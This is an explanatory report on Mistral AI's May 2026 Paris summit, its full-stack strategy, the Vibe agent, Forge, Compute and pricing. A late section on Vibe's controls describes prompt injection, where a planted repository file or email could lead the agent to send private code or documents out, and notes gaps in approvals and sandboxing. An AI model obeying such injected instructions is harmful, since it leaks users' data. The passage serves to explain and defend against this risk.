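# Mistral's AI Now Summit of May 2026 and its move from model provider to full-stack AI company

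## What was the AI Now Summit, and what company held it?

The AI Now Summit was the first conference held by Mistral AI, a French artificial intelligence company. It took place in Paris on 28 May 2026. Mistral used it to rename its chat assistant, launch an offer for industrial engineers, announce a data centre and present large, mostly European customers. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, justified all of this in the keynote by saying that a company selling AI to businesses needs to "own the full stack" (VentureBeat, 2026). The full stack consists of the computing hardware, models, developer platform, applications and services that an organisation needs to use AI. Mistral had become known for one part of this stack, the models.

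### The company

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. According to AI Productivity's *Notes From Mistral AI's AI Now Summit in Paris*, they had been researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. By the time of the summit, Lacroix was chief technology officer and Lample was chief scientist.

Their first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023. The "7B" refers to its roughly seven billion parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how a language model responds. That was small even in 2023. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that the founders chose this size because developers were already building on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's model, and his team thought it could make a much better model of the same size. The team started with no GPUs, the chips that do most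 AI computing, and eventually trained Mistral 7B on about 500 of them.

Mistral 7B was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters and run it on their own machines. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification. Some later models had stricter terms. Mistral AI's blog archive includes a "Non-Production License" from May 2024 which, as its name suggests, does not cover commercial deployment. Businesses therefore need to check the licence before building on an open-weight model.

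A model provider is a company that mainly sells trained models, either by licence or through an interface that other software calls. Mistral opened such an interface, La Plateforme, in December 2023, and released Le Chat, a chat assistant for the general public, in February 2024. Nick Patience's analyst note for the Futurum Group, *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI* (2026), describes the earlier Mistral as a company that trained and licensed models and relied on cloud providers for inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Unlike a training run, which ends, inference needs chips for as long as customers keep sending requests.

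Mistral had 15 employees when it began working with its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas, in 2023. At the summit, it said it had 1,000. It had offices in Paris, London, Amsterdam, Munich, San Francisco and Singapore, and was adding one in Linz, according to The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF*. Investors valued the company at €11.7 billion in September 2025 and, a year later, after the summit, invested another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026).

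### What its customers want

Most of Mistral's business is with companies and governments, many of which handle data they do not want to send to an outside cloud service. Open weights let these customers run a model on-premises, meaning on their own hardware and inside their own network. BNP Paribas does this in Belgium for "know your customer" checks, the identity and background checks that banks must carry out on clients. *Notes from the AI Now Summit by Mistral* (Koen van Gilst, 2026), a developer's account of the day, reports that the sensitive data stays inside the bank.

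A related worry is about AI sovereignty, the control that a country or organisation has over the models, data and computing it depends on, including whose law applies to them. The usual example is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities, under certain circumstances, compel American cloud providers to hand over data even when it is stored abroad. In Business Insider's *I Went to Mistral's Summit and Heard a Clear Message About AI* (2026), Andrew Parker of the firm 7SG, who attended the summit, cited that risk to explain why European governments and companies are building their own private clouds. Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping group CMA CGM, made the point more mildly on stage: "Having a French solution is definitely helpful."

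The term "agent" came up all day, meaning a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a code editor. For example, if a user has missed a week of work, a chatbot can only suggest how to catch up, but an agent with access to the user's inbox and calendar can read both and draft replies for the user to approve.

### The day at the Carrousel du Louvre

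The summit ran from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on Thursday, 28 May 2026, at the Carrousel du Louvre, the event space under the museum's glass pyramid. VentureBeat mistakenly put it on a Wednesday, but The Next Web, Business Insider and *AI Now Summit*, a notice from the shipping group CMA CGM, give the correct day.

Before the summit, Mistral AI's event site, *AI Now Summit*, advertised an expected audience of "1,400+ leaders, builders and innovators". Martin Zeps, who leads the AI business of Latvia's largest mobile operator, told Business Insider that Mistral had announced the event only a month earlier and that he had expected a small gathering but found it "huge". Tickets were priced at 390 for the first 200 people to register and 690 for everyone else, with no currency shown. A later version of Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit* lists the cheaper tickets as sold out and describes three stages: one for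 executives, with sessions on energy, manufacturing and public services; one for engineers; and one for workshops and product demonstrations, some of them only ten minutes long.

Mistral sold platinum, silver and startup sponsorships, and promised sponsors "high-quality leads", meaning potential buyers. Sail Reply, a consultancy within the Italian group Reply that works exclusively with Mistral's technology, was a silver sponsor. The summit was in large part a sales event, and Patience also calls it a customer event. This context matters when reading the praise customers gave from the stage.

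The speakers came from industry, government and academia. Mistral AI's *Speakers* page lists Arnaud Hubaux, head of the AI programme at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines and Mistral's largest shareholder, and Anna Pettersson Westerberg, director general of the Swedish Pensions Agency. Parker was struck by how many ministers and government officials spoke. Anna Dolganov, a Roman historian at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, was among the more unusual guests. Van Gilst very much enjoyed the talk on her field, which described how an Austrian team had adapted Codestral, Mistral's code-writing model, to read scraps of ancient papyrus from a collection of 180,000 documents. The job would have taken over a century by hand.

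The three founders gave the opening keynote, which lasted nearly an hour. Mensch set out the strategy and the industrial plans. Lacroix covered the data centres and the new assistant, and Lample discussed the models, including a larger one he promised for the summer.

### What Mistral announced

The company posted a summary of the main items the same day, Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026). With the announcements that Mistral left out of the summary but its partners and reporters covered, the list is as follows:

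- Vibe, an agent for office work and programming, replaced Le Chat.
- Mistral for Industrial Engineering combined language models with physics AI, models that learn from the results of physical simulations and predict new ones much faster, for makers of aircraft, cars and semiconductors.
- A data centre at Les Ulis, south of Paris, with 10 megawatts of capacity for inference, was to open in the third quarter of 2026.
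- Search Toolkit gave developers an open-source framework for building search systems.
- Airbus (2026) agreed to buy licences for all of Mistral's products, for use across its aircraft, helicopter, defence and space businesses.
- BMW took on Mistral as a partner in training models on its archive of crash-simulation data, as Quartz (2026) reported.
- EDF (2026), the French state-owned electricity company, signed a five-year agreement on AI for nuclear engineering, maintenance and construction, which leaves out the control systems of its power plants.
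- CMA CGM said that from 1 June it would start rolling out MAIA, an agent platform it had developed with Mistral, for nearly 80,000 employees.
- Amazon was working with Mistral to improve Alexa+, its voice assistant, in languages other than English.

Reports differ on which customers belong to which product. The Next Web names Airbus, BMW, EDF and CMA CGM as launch customers of the industrial engineering offer. Mistral's summary names Airbus, BMW and ASML under that heading and mentions neither EDF nor CMA CGM. The companies' own descriptions fit Mistral's version better. EDF's agreement largely covers chat agents that search decades of technical records, and CMA CGM's MAIA is a platform for office and logistics staff, so neither has much to do with simulating physics.

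### What was new on 28 May

Some of what Mistral announced at the summit was new. The Les Ulis site had not been announced before, although Mistral was already running a larger data centre south of Paris. Search Toolkit came out the same day, and CMA CGM was already using it. Airbus and EDF announced their agreements on 28 May, but Airbus said work had already begun in some of the areas its agreement covers.

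Mistral first used the name Vibe in December 2025, for a coding tool that runs in the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions. According to Patience, the company launched remote coding agents, which work in the cloud, and a new model, Mistral Medium 3.5, on 29 April 2026. InfoQ (2026) covered that release and described a Work Mode inside Le Chat that could already carry out multi-step tasks across a user's other applications. The summit added a single name and licence for both kinds of work, a web page for running the coding agents, and an extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, according to Mistral AI's *Vibe gets to work* (2026). Patience calls the summit's part in this "repackaging", which is fair given the earlier release dates.

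Mistral's industrial offer relied on its purchase of Emmi AI, which it had announced the week before. Emmi AI, a Vienna company with more than 30 researchers and engineers, builds models of airflow, heat and stress in materials. Marchandon and Howcroft reported the purchase for Reuters on Tuesday 19 May, and Latvia's investment agency, LIAA, published Mistral's press release the same day as *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026). Mistral gives later dates, with 22 May in its summit summary and 23 May on its blog post about the deal, *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026).

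Several of the customers featured at the summit were not new either. CMA CGM invested in Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and signed a five-year partnership in April 2025, under which around twenty Mistral engineers were embedded in its teams. Only the MAIA rollout was new. ASML led Mistral's September 2025 funding round, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told shareholders in April 2026 that Mistral's models were helping to find faults in its machines and that each such case could save ten hours of downtime. Mensch also spoke of work for six governments, including France, Morocco and Singapore, but Mistral had launched its programme for public services, AI for Citizens, in July 2025. VentureBeat and van Gilst both describe the Amazon work, but neither says when it began, so it is unclear whether it was new.

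Mistral announced Mistral Compute, its data-centre business, in June 2025, and in March 2026 it launched Forge, a system with which customers train models on their own data. The company had therefore been moving beyond models for nearly a year before Mensch spoke at the Louvre. Van Gilst came away thinking that Mistral was "no longer just a model company". *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026), an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, described "less a rupture than an acceleration" and pointed out that no amounts were published for the EDF, BMW and Airbus deals. These views can both be right, since Mistral could have changed its business well before the summit, but it may also have described an old business in new words.

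## What does "owning the full stack" mean, and why does Mistral want it?

Mensch said in the keynote that the need to own the full stack was one of Mistral's two "convictions". He described Mistral's business as "transforming electrons into tokens and intelligence", VentureBeat reported. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

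Mensch meant that Mistral would own the stack, but Mistral also promises ownership to customers on its home page: "We make the models. You keep them." A company that buys everything from one supplier normally becomes more dependent on it, so Mistral can keep both promises only if customers are free to replace a layer or leave it out. When they do, Mistral earns nothing from them for its own version of that layer but still has to pay for it.

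### What Mistral has at each layer

The bottom layer is computing. Mistral Compute rents out chips through services that ranged at launch "from bare-metal servers to fully-managed PaaS" (Mistral, 2025). A bare-metal customer gets physical machines and installs its own software on them. With PaaS (platform as a service), Mistral maintains the machines and the customer only runs its own applications. Mistral operates data centres near Paris, is developing another site in Sweden, and buys its chips from Nvidia.

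Renting out chips also requires software that assigns work to machines. Mistral acquired such software in February 2026 by buying Koyeb, a Paris start-up, in its first acquisition. Koyeb's platform is "serverless", meaning developers hand over a program and never deal with the servers it runs on. The platform starts more copies of the program when requests increase and shuts them all down when there are none, which frees the hardware for other users. It also provides sandboxes, where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside them. Koyeb (2026) said it was running tens of thousands of applications in ten locations and would become "a core component of Mistral Compute". It had 13 employees, according to Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb*.

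The second layer is the models. Mistral used to sell separate models for images, reasoning and programming. By the summit it had combined all three in Mistral Medium 3.5, then its flagship, while keeping small specialist models for jobs such as reading scanned documents and transcribing speech. Large 4, the larger model that Lample had promised for the summer, came out on 6 October 2026. It has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026). Mistral promised the weights for 27 October, and on 29 October Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported their release.

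The developer platform sits above the models and is for customers' own programmers. Its centre is Studio, which Mistral launched in October 2025 for building agents and applications and supervising them in use. Studio keeps a register of a company's agents, models, datasets and tools. Since July 2026 it has also tracked versions of prompts and of skills, which are written instructions for an agent's recurring tasks. A bank that has to explain a decision to a regulator needs records like these. Mistral has also built Koyeb's technology into Studio, so that customers can run what they build on Mistral's hardware or their own.

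Two other products on this layer adapt AI to a company's private knowledge, in different ways. Forge changes the model itself. Mistral's *Forge* describes the process in six stages:

1. Data preparation: Forge generates extra training examples in the customer's own terminology, including rare situations that its real records seldom contain.
2. Training: the model learns from large volumes of the company's documents, code or other data.
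3. Alignment: further training on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers teaches the model the company's standards. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest alone.
4. Evaluation: the customer tests the model against its own business measures, and repeats the tests whenever the data or the model changes.
5. Lifecycle management: Forge records each version of the model and its data, so that the company can go back to an earlier one.
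6. Inference: the finished model runs in a private cloud, on the customer's premises or on Mistral Compute.

The named customers include ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, conceded to VentureBeat at the launch that not everyone needs this: "A lot of the existing models can get you very far." Her case for Forge was that a company's competitors can use the same models, so it needs something else to set it apart.

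Search Toolkit finds relevant documents for a model to read, without changing the model itself. It splits a company's files into passages, indexes them, and searches them by keyword, by meaning, or by both. To search by meaning, it turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It also measures how many of the relevant passages a search found and how many of its results were relevant, so when an assistant gives a bad answer, developers can check whether the search or the model failed. Mistral's *Introducing Search Toolkit* (2026) gives an example from CMA CGM, a shipping group that also owns French news media. Its system processes audio from three sources and alerts journalists to possible fake news within 15 seconds. The toolkit is open source, so Mistral presumably expects to earn money from the models and computing that customers use with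 it.

The application layer is for employees who don't program, and here Mistral has Vibe, its agent for office work and coding.

The last layer is services, meaning people who make the other layers work inside a particular company. Mistral says its experts train models jointly with customers and have set up more than ten AI labs with them. It also relies on consultancies. Accenture signed a multi-year agreement in February 2026 and became a Mistral customer itself. Reply, the parent of the summit sponsor Sail Reply, is also a Forge customer. These partners matter because more service work requires more people, and Accenture can supply far more consultants than Mistral, a company of 1,000.

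Definitions of the stack vary. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* lists models, developer tools, applications and computing, but not services, while van Gilst, who spent a day at the summit, counted consultancy as a layer. In its September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral called itself the only AI company in the world building the full stack. That claim is hard to accept, because Google designs its own chips, runs data centres, trains both closed and open-weight models, and sells a cloud platform and office software. Mistral differs from Google in its European base and its practice of releasing the weights of its largest model.

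### How the strategy developed

In January 2025 Mistral still depended on other companies to reach many of its customers. Fortune (2025) reported that distribution deals with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had made its products easier to get. Mensch was already selling control over data, but through models that customers installed on their own infrastructure.

A month later, at the AI Action Summit, a government gathering in Paris, he said Mistral had gone from "a science company" to one "providing solutions to enterprises". The quotation appears in Kowatek's *Mistral gets down to business*, a copy of a TechCrunch article. The article also offers a less flattering explanation for the change. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released open-weight models that performed better than Mistral's, and OpenAI had raised $18 billion. Mistral could not beat its rivals on quality or money, so it had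 reason to compete on something else. French Tech Journal's *From Code to Commerce* likewise described a "flood of business deals" amid mounting doubts that Mistral could compete.

Mistral Compute followed on 11 June 2025. Mistral said it had struggled with expensive, scarce chips and "patchy" software for running them, and that after building a system to train its own models, it decided to offer that system to others. This was its biggest step, because it was now selling the same service as the cloud providers that distributed its models. VentureBeat presented the launch as a challenge to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds from a company that Microsoft had backed.

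Studio came in October 2025 and Koyeb in February 2026. The Koyeb deal was small, but Cafetech's *Les nouvelles ambitions de Mistral* cited it and the Swedish data centre as signs that Mistral wanted to build "a true cloud". Forge followed on 17 March. By the summit on 28 May, Mistral already had a product at every layer, and Mensch's announcement that a provider must own the full stack gave those products a common rationale.

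Since then computing has become more prominent. On 11 August 2026 Mistral announced that its platform would also run other companies' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Mistral is acting like a cloud provider here, since it earns money from the computing whichever model the customer picks.

Mistral also changed its website. At the time of the September funding round, the menu began with "Products" and had a heading for "Developers", for whom Mistral had made its first model. By the autumn, the main headings were "Research", "Sovereign AI", "Cloud", "Customers" and "Company", and the products were listed under "Sovereign AI". Mistral now advertises dedicated chips in Europe alongside its agents and models, for companies that don't want to build or run their own infrastructure.

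### The argument for owning every layer

In the keynote, Lacroix said that computing was becoming "supply constrained" and that Mistral was building data centres to "secure compute capacity not only for ourselves but also for our customers". A provider that rents its chips may face higher prices or lose the machines to another customer. Patience, the Futurum analyst, agrees that a vendor running its own inference hardware can give firmer guarantees about availability, response times and where the data stays. In August Mistral began to sell such guarantees, announcing in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* a "priority tier" with a contractual commitment on uptime. It also let customers choose whether their requests are processed in Europe or the United States.

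Another reason is control of data. If a bank's documents pass through a model from one company, a cloud from another and an agent from a third, the bank has to check three contracts and possibly three legal systems. With one European supplier it has fewer to check, but still some, because even Mistral's regional service allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Control of data also only partly supports owning the full stack, because a customer can keep its data in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines, without using Mistral's data centres. In the same August announcement, Mistral wrote that most of its customers work this way, in their own data centres or cloud environments.

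The cost argument starts with the number of tokens agents use. At each step of a task, the model has to process its instructions and everything that has happened so far. For example, an agent that takes 20 steps and processes 10,000 tokens at each one uses 200,000 tokens on a single task. Providers can lower the cost by storing and reusing part of that work. In the keynote, Lample called such systems "extremely token-hungry" and expected them to bring back small, efficient models.

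Owning the hardware could help here as well, since a provider with its own chips doesn't pay a cloud company's margin on each of those tokens. But it pays for the chips even when no one is using them. Data centres therefore make agents cheaper only if Mistral keeps the chips busy, and Koyeb's software for sharing machines between customers is one way to do that.

Large 4 complicates Lample's point about small models. It uses about 5 per cent of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests, but the entire model must still fit in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes about a terabyte, several times what a single AI chip can hold. Fewer customers can run such a model on their own premises, which gives Mistral a better reason to host it for them.

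The last argument, and perhaps the most convincing, is about income. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without buying computing from its maker. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai also offer such models, and FrenchWeb concludes that openness is no longer enough to set Mistral apart. Mistral therefore has to earn money from what large organisations need around the model. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) points out that before a model with a good benchmark score becomes a tool in daily use at a bank, someone has to connect the databases, manage who may see what, monitor the answers and guarantee that the service stays up. Mistral can charge for all of that, even if the customer has downloaded the model.

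### Objections

Each added layer also brings costs, and computing is the most expensive. An AI laboratory hires researchers and buys time on chips. FW.MEDIA explains that an infrastructure company must also find land, secure electricity, install thousands of chips, keep them running and replace them before they are out of date. Mistral plans to spend €4 billion on data centres in France and Sweden, twenty times the €200 million it earned in 2025. The chips start ageing once installed, so slow sales would hurt an infrastructure company much more than one that only trains models.

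Mistral has responded by asking customers to commit early. Under a scheme it announced in August, customers promise to buy computing for several years and receive "European Compute Units", which they can spend on any product on Mistral Compute. These commitments help Mistral justify building and shift some of the risk of idle chips to customers, who in return get capacity that may be hard to find elsewhere. The scheme fits poorly with the claim in the September funding announcement that customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". A company that has committed to Mistral's computing for years can't easily switch data centres, although it can still switch models.

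VentureBeat also raised the risk of stretching the company "too thin". Its thousand people would be a large staff for a research laboratory, but Mistral now competes in chip rental, model training, developer tools, office software and consulting at once. At each layer it faces a rival with more money or better access to customers. On 6 October, the day Mistral presented Large 4, OpenAI announced a wider partnership with Atlassian to put its GPT-6 models into software that many office teams already use, whereas Mistral has to persuade those teams to adopt a new tool. Retiring the separate image, reasoning and coding models saves some effort, but most of the new layers came with new products to maintain. FrenchWeb, which is broadly friendly to the strategy, says the next challenge is to make these activities work together without taking on the constraints of all of them.

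Google, Microsoft and Amazon are partners that distribute Mistral's models, but they also compete with its cloud. Amazon is working with Mistral on Alexa+, and in December 2025 it launched Nova Forge, a service for building custom models that resembles Mistral's Forge in purpose and name. Mistral has promised since June 2025 to keep its models on the big clouds, and it repeated this in August 2026. So far there is no sign of a break. The more immediate threat is that these companies copy Mistral's selling point. Patience notes that all three are building sovereign and on-premises services for the same regulated industries, and they can offer them to businesses that already use their clouds.

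The final objection is that many customers may want only one layer. Matt Asay made a version of this case in a column that Le Monde Informatique published in French as *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*. He would not bet on Mistral if the market were simply a race to build the biggest model. But he argues that companies will eventually want the security, predictability and control they expect from other software, and that Mistral could supply the layer that lets them integrate models without depending on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. That description fits Studio far better than a chain of data centres. Asay's renewed interest in Mistral is partly personal, because Brian Hall, who once hired him at Amazon's cloud business, had just become Mistral's marketing chief.

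Lacroix said at a Fortune conference in Aspen, eleven days after the summit, that the aim was to give customers "the choice on all layers of the stack" over where each part of their work runs. For example, he said, a company might keep agents that handle private material on its own premises and send heavier inference to a data centre in its own country (Gerut, 2026, *'Getting control where we can'*).

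This product policy is sensible and fits how Mistral's customers behave, but it is a weaker claim than Mensch's. It requires a provider to offer the full stack while letting customers choose at every layer, and some customers will take only a small part. Lacroix's flexibility therefore addresses the worry about lock-in but worsens the one about capital, because Mistral must pay for data centres however much of the stack its customers use.

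### BNP Paribas, layer by layer

Mistral's most detailed customer example is BNP Paribas. In a video testimonial shown at the summit, a bank representative said that agents for "know your customer" checks had cut the share of incomplete files from 80 to 10 per cent, and processing time from weeks to days. The language-model platform in the bank's corporate and institutional division had reached 65,000 users.

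Each item missing from a file can mean going back to the client and waiting for a reply, so it is plausible that fewer gaps would save weeks. But the figures are the customer's own, from a sales event, and VentureBeat's account doesn't include the number of files, the period covered or how the bank counted. A complete file can also still lead to the wrong conclusion about a client. The 65,000 users have access to the platform as a whole, so that number is weak evidence about the identity checks or how often anyone uses the platform.

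BNP Paribas also has a financial interest in Mistral's success. It was one of seven banks that lent the company $830 million for data centres in March 2026, and its corporate and institutional arm owns shares in Mistral and invested again in September. The figures may still be accurate, but an outside audit would be stronger evidence.

The bank owns the computing layer and runs Mistral's models on its own premises to meet its security rules. VentureBeat calls the platform the bank's own and doesn't mention Studio or Vibe in connection with it, and the agents do a specialised banking job that no general office assistant covers. On services, the two companies began working together in 2023, when Mistral had no data centre to offer. Mistral's best-documented success therefore required a good enough model that the bank could install itself, and the work of fitting that model to a slow and tedious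 process. Contrary to what the keynote would suggest, it did not require Mistral to own the full stack.

The bank may later want more of Mistral's stack. It was a launch partner of Mistral Compute in June 2025, and Mistral's August announcement describes customers who run their own infrastructure and add capacity from Mistral's data centres as their use of AI grows.

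## What changed when Le Chat became Vibe?

Vibe combines Mistral's chat assistant with its programming tool, and is the part of the full stack that most of a customer's employees will see. It also creates demand for the layers below it, because every task an employee gives Vibe runs on a model and, unless the customer hosts that model, on computing that Mistral supplies.

### From two tools to one

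When Le Chat opened in February 2024, users could talk to one of three Mistral models and do little else. According to Mistral's *Changelog* (2026), the company added web search, image generation and Canvas in November 2024. Canvas is an editor for working on a document with the assistant. By May 2026, Le Chat also had a voice mode, memory and a research function.

Vibe was a separate tool for programmers. Version 2.0, released on 27 January 2026, could pass jobs such as testing to subagents, which are helper agents with their own instructions. When a request was ambiguous, it prompted the programmer to clarify.

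In its launch post, Mistral AI promised "one agent and one licence across work and code". The single licence wasn't really new. Le Chat's Pro and Team plans had included the coding tool since January, for the same $14.99 and $24.99 a month, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches terminal-based coding agent Vibe 2.0*. The single agent had three modes at first: Work for office tasks, Code for programming, and Chat, which preserved the old Le Chat. Users kept their accounts, plans and conversations.

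The Decoder's *Mistral rebrands LeChat as Vibe* called the change "more merger than relaunch", and Patience similarly described it as repackaging. But with the merger, Mistral wants users to hand whole jobs to Vibe rather than just ask a chatbot for answers. Mistral said at the launch that it would soon retire Chat mode.

### Harnesses, connectors and skills

A language model only produces text. For it to send an email, other software has to recognise a request for the email tool in that text, run the tool and pass the result back to the model. This software is called the harness, and it also holds the agent's instructions, memory and permissions. Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently if their harnesses differ. Vibe's command-line tool and VS Code extension run on the same harness, so programmers get the same features in both.

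A coding agent probably also suits office work because the two kinds of work have a similar structure, though Mistral AI didn't explain this in its launch post. A coding agent reads files, decides on a step, changes something, checks the result and asks for help if it gets stuck. It can follow the same steps with emails and spreadsheets to produce a report.

However, mistakes in office work are harder to catch and undo than mistakes in code. A programmer can test new code and reverse a bad change, but there is no automatic test for whether a report stresses the right points, and an email usually can't be taken back. An office agent therefore needs the closest supervision just before it sends or changes something.

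Connectors link the agent to other applications. At launch, Vibe had them for Google Workspace, Outlook, SharePoint, Slack and GitHub, among others. Customers could add their own through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside software. A single connector contains many functions, and the one for Linear, a project-tracking tool, has dozens, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. Some functions only read information, such as a list of open tasks, and others create, change, send or delete something.

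Each skill is a folder with a text file of instructions for a recurring task and any related templates or examples. To save space, Vibe first reads only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens. It loads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and the extra files when it needs them. Mistral's *Reuse work with Skills* lists 12 built-in skills, which therefore take up only about 1,200 tokens at the start of a session. One looks for weak points in a user's plan, and another prepares meeting briefings.

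After finishing a task, users can also ask Vibe to "turn this into a Skill" and then edit the draft. Skills use an open standard started by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. This should reduce lock-in by making it easier for a company to move its skills to another supplier.

### A task in Work Mode

Suppose a manager wants to send her team an update with the latest sales figures. She tells Vibe what she needs, which spreadsheet to use and how long the update should be. If she leaves out something important, Vibe may ask about it first, such as which of two projects she means.

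Mistral AI promised in its launch post that Vibe "maps out a plan and gets your sign-off before it starts", but its documentation contradicts this. *Safety and approvals* states that "There is no upfront plan to approve" and that Vibe starts immediately, showing a to-do list on longer tasks and ticking off items as it goes. *Run your first Vibe Work task* also describes an immediate start. The documentation is probably right, since people use it to operate the product. If so, users have to watch the first steps to catch a bad plan.

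To prepare an update, for example, Vibe can search a user's inbox and calendar, read a spreadsheet and write a draft in Canvas for the user to edit. The user can open each step to see which tool Vibe used, what it passed to the tool and what came back. If a sales figure looks wrong, the user can check whether Vibe read the wrong file.

So far, Vibe has changed nothing outside its own window. Before sending the email, it stops and gives her three options. "Continue" allows this one action, "Always allow" also allows later actions of the same kind during the session, and "Decline" cancels it. She can press a stop button while an action is running, but Mistral doesn't guarantee that the action will stop in time.

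If she wants an update every Monday, she can schedule the task. Vibe can repeat it daily, weekly, monthly or yearly, and tells her when each result is ready. But if she wants Vibe to send the email while she is away, she has to authorise that in advance and so give up the approval step, which is Work Mode's main safeguard. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* recommends unattended runs for work that only involves reading, such as summaries.

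### A session in Code Mode

The web version of Code Mode works with GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code and review each other's changes. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository and usually make changes on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged.

Mistral's *Get started with Vibe Code Web* and Mistral's *Sessions* describe a session that, for a programmer with a failing test, would go as follows:

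1. Connection: the programmer gives Mistral's GitHub app access to the repository and describes the problem.
2. Sandbox: Vibe creates a temporary machine in the cloud, used only for this session, and copies the code onto it.
3. Work: the agent reads the relevant files, plans a step, edits the code or runs a command, and reports the result. It repeats this until it finishes or has a question.
4. Inspection: the programmer can follow every command and its output, and see which files have changed.
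5. Pull request: the agent saves its changes on a branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to add them to the main version. Colleagues review it on GitHub, where the team's usual rules on tests and approvals still apply.
6. Follow-up: the programmer can paste in a reviewer's comment, and the agent continues on the same branch.

A session can last up to 24 hours, but ends after three hours if the agent is waiting for a reply. Vibe then deletes the sandbox, so any work that hasn't reached GitHub is lost. Several sessions can run at once, even when the programmer's computer is off.

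At launch, programmers had less control than Mistral AI's announcement suggested. The announcement described them managing sensitive actions and inspecting "diffs", which show changes line by line, as the agent wrote code. But Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* lists approvals and a full display of diffs among features planned for after the launch. Programmers also couldn't yet stop a session by hand, so if they saw the agent make a mistake, they had to wait until it finished or asked a question.

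The launch post also described a command called /teleport, which moves a live session from the terminal to the cloud. The post said it moved sessions "between your terminal and the cloud", but Mistral's *Teleport from CLI to web* says it works only in that one direction. Vibe summarises the conversation, copies the current state of the code, including unsaved work on the branch, and continues in a sandbox. This lets a programmer close a laptop during a long job.

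The /teleport command, which moves a Vibe terminal session to the cloud, requires a paid plan, a GitHub repository and a model run by Mistral. A company that hosts its own model can use Vibe in the terminal but can't move those sessions to the cloud. Many of the customers most concerned about sovereignty host their own models, and some may also not want to depend on GitHub, so Vibe's local tools suit them better than its cloud coding.

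### What the controls leave to the user

Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes the four permission levels Vibe had by November 2026 when running on a programmer's own machine. The strictest asks before using any tool. The default lets Vibe edit files but asks before most commands, and the loosest approves everything. The remaining level, "smart approve", uses a second model to check each action and lets Vibe carry out those classified as safe. This reduces interruptions, but an action wrongly classified as safe runs with the same access as the programmer's account. Mistral recommends the strictest level or an isolated environment for untrusted code. Approvals also worked in cloud sessions by November 2026.

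The cloud sandbox reduces a different risk by preventing an agent from reaching the programmer's computer, other users' sessions or repositories the programmer hasn't authorised. But the agent has open internet access so that it can install software and look things up. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* warns users to keep passwords and keys for live systems out of the sandbox, and says that users can't yet restrict which sites the sandbox contacts.

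Internet access matters because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. For example, a file in a repository might tell the agent to send private code to an outside address. Mistral's *Security* lists two protections: users can see everything the agent does, and GitHub's review rules still apply. Review happens after the agent has done its work, so it can keep bad code out of the main version but can't recover data that has already left the sandbox. Being able to see what the agent does only helps if someone is watching, and Code Mode is attractive partly because it can work unattended.

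Work Mode presumably has the same problem, since anyone can email its user. The approval step helps because Vibe would need permission before forwarding a private document. But a scheduled task that reads the inbox every morning and already has permission to send messages lacks that protection. It is safest to have such a task write a summary and leave the sending to a person.

Approval also doesn't make the content correct, since the manager may approve an email to the right people with the wrong sales figure in it. Mistral tells users to treat results as drafts and to check names, dates and numbers against the original sources. Checking a short update is quick, but checking a long report drawn from dozens of documents could use up much of the time the agent saved.

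### Prices and limits

Vibe launched with a free plan, two paid plans with fixed prices, and an Enterprise plan with negotiated prices. Pro cost 14.99 a month and Team 24.99 per user a month, in dollars or euros and before tax. The fixed prices were the same in October, when Mistral's *Pricing* gave most of the details below:

| | Pro | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Price per user per month | 14.99 | 24.99 |
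| Monthly price for 20 users | 299.80 | 499.80 |
| Messages | Up to 6 times the free plan | Up to 6 times the free plan |
| Web searches | Up to 5 times the free plan | Up to 5 times the free plan |
| "Flash answers" per day | 150 | 200 |
| Storage per user | Up to 15 GB | Up to 30 GB |
| Shared workspace with admin tools | No | Yes |

A company with 20 users would pay 200 more a month for Team, or 2,400 a year. Annual billing lowered the Team price to 19.99 at launch, which would halve the difference. The extra money mainly pays for storage, data export and control over employees' accounts, and buys little additional usage. That control is worth more to a bank than to a small design studio, because someone at the bank has to decide which connectors employees may use.

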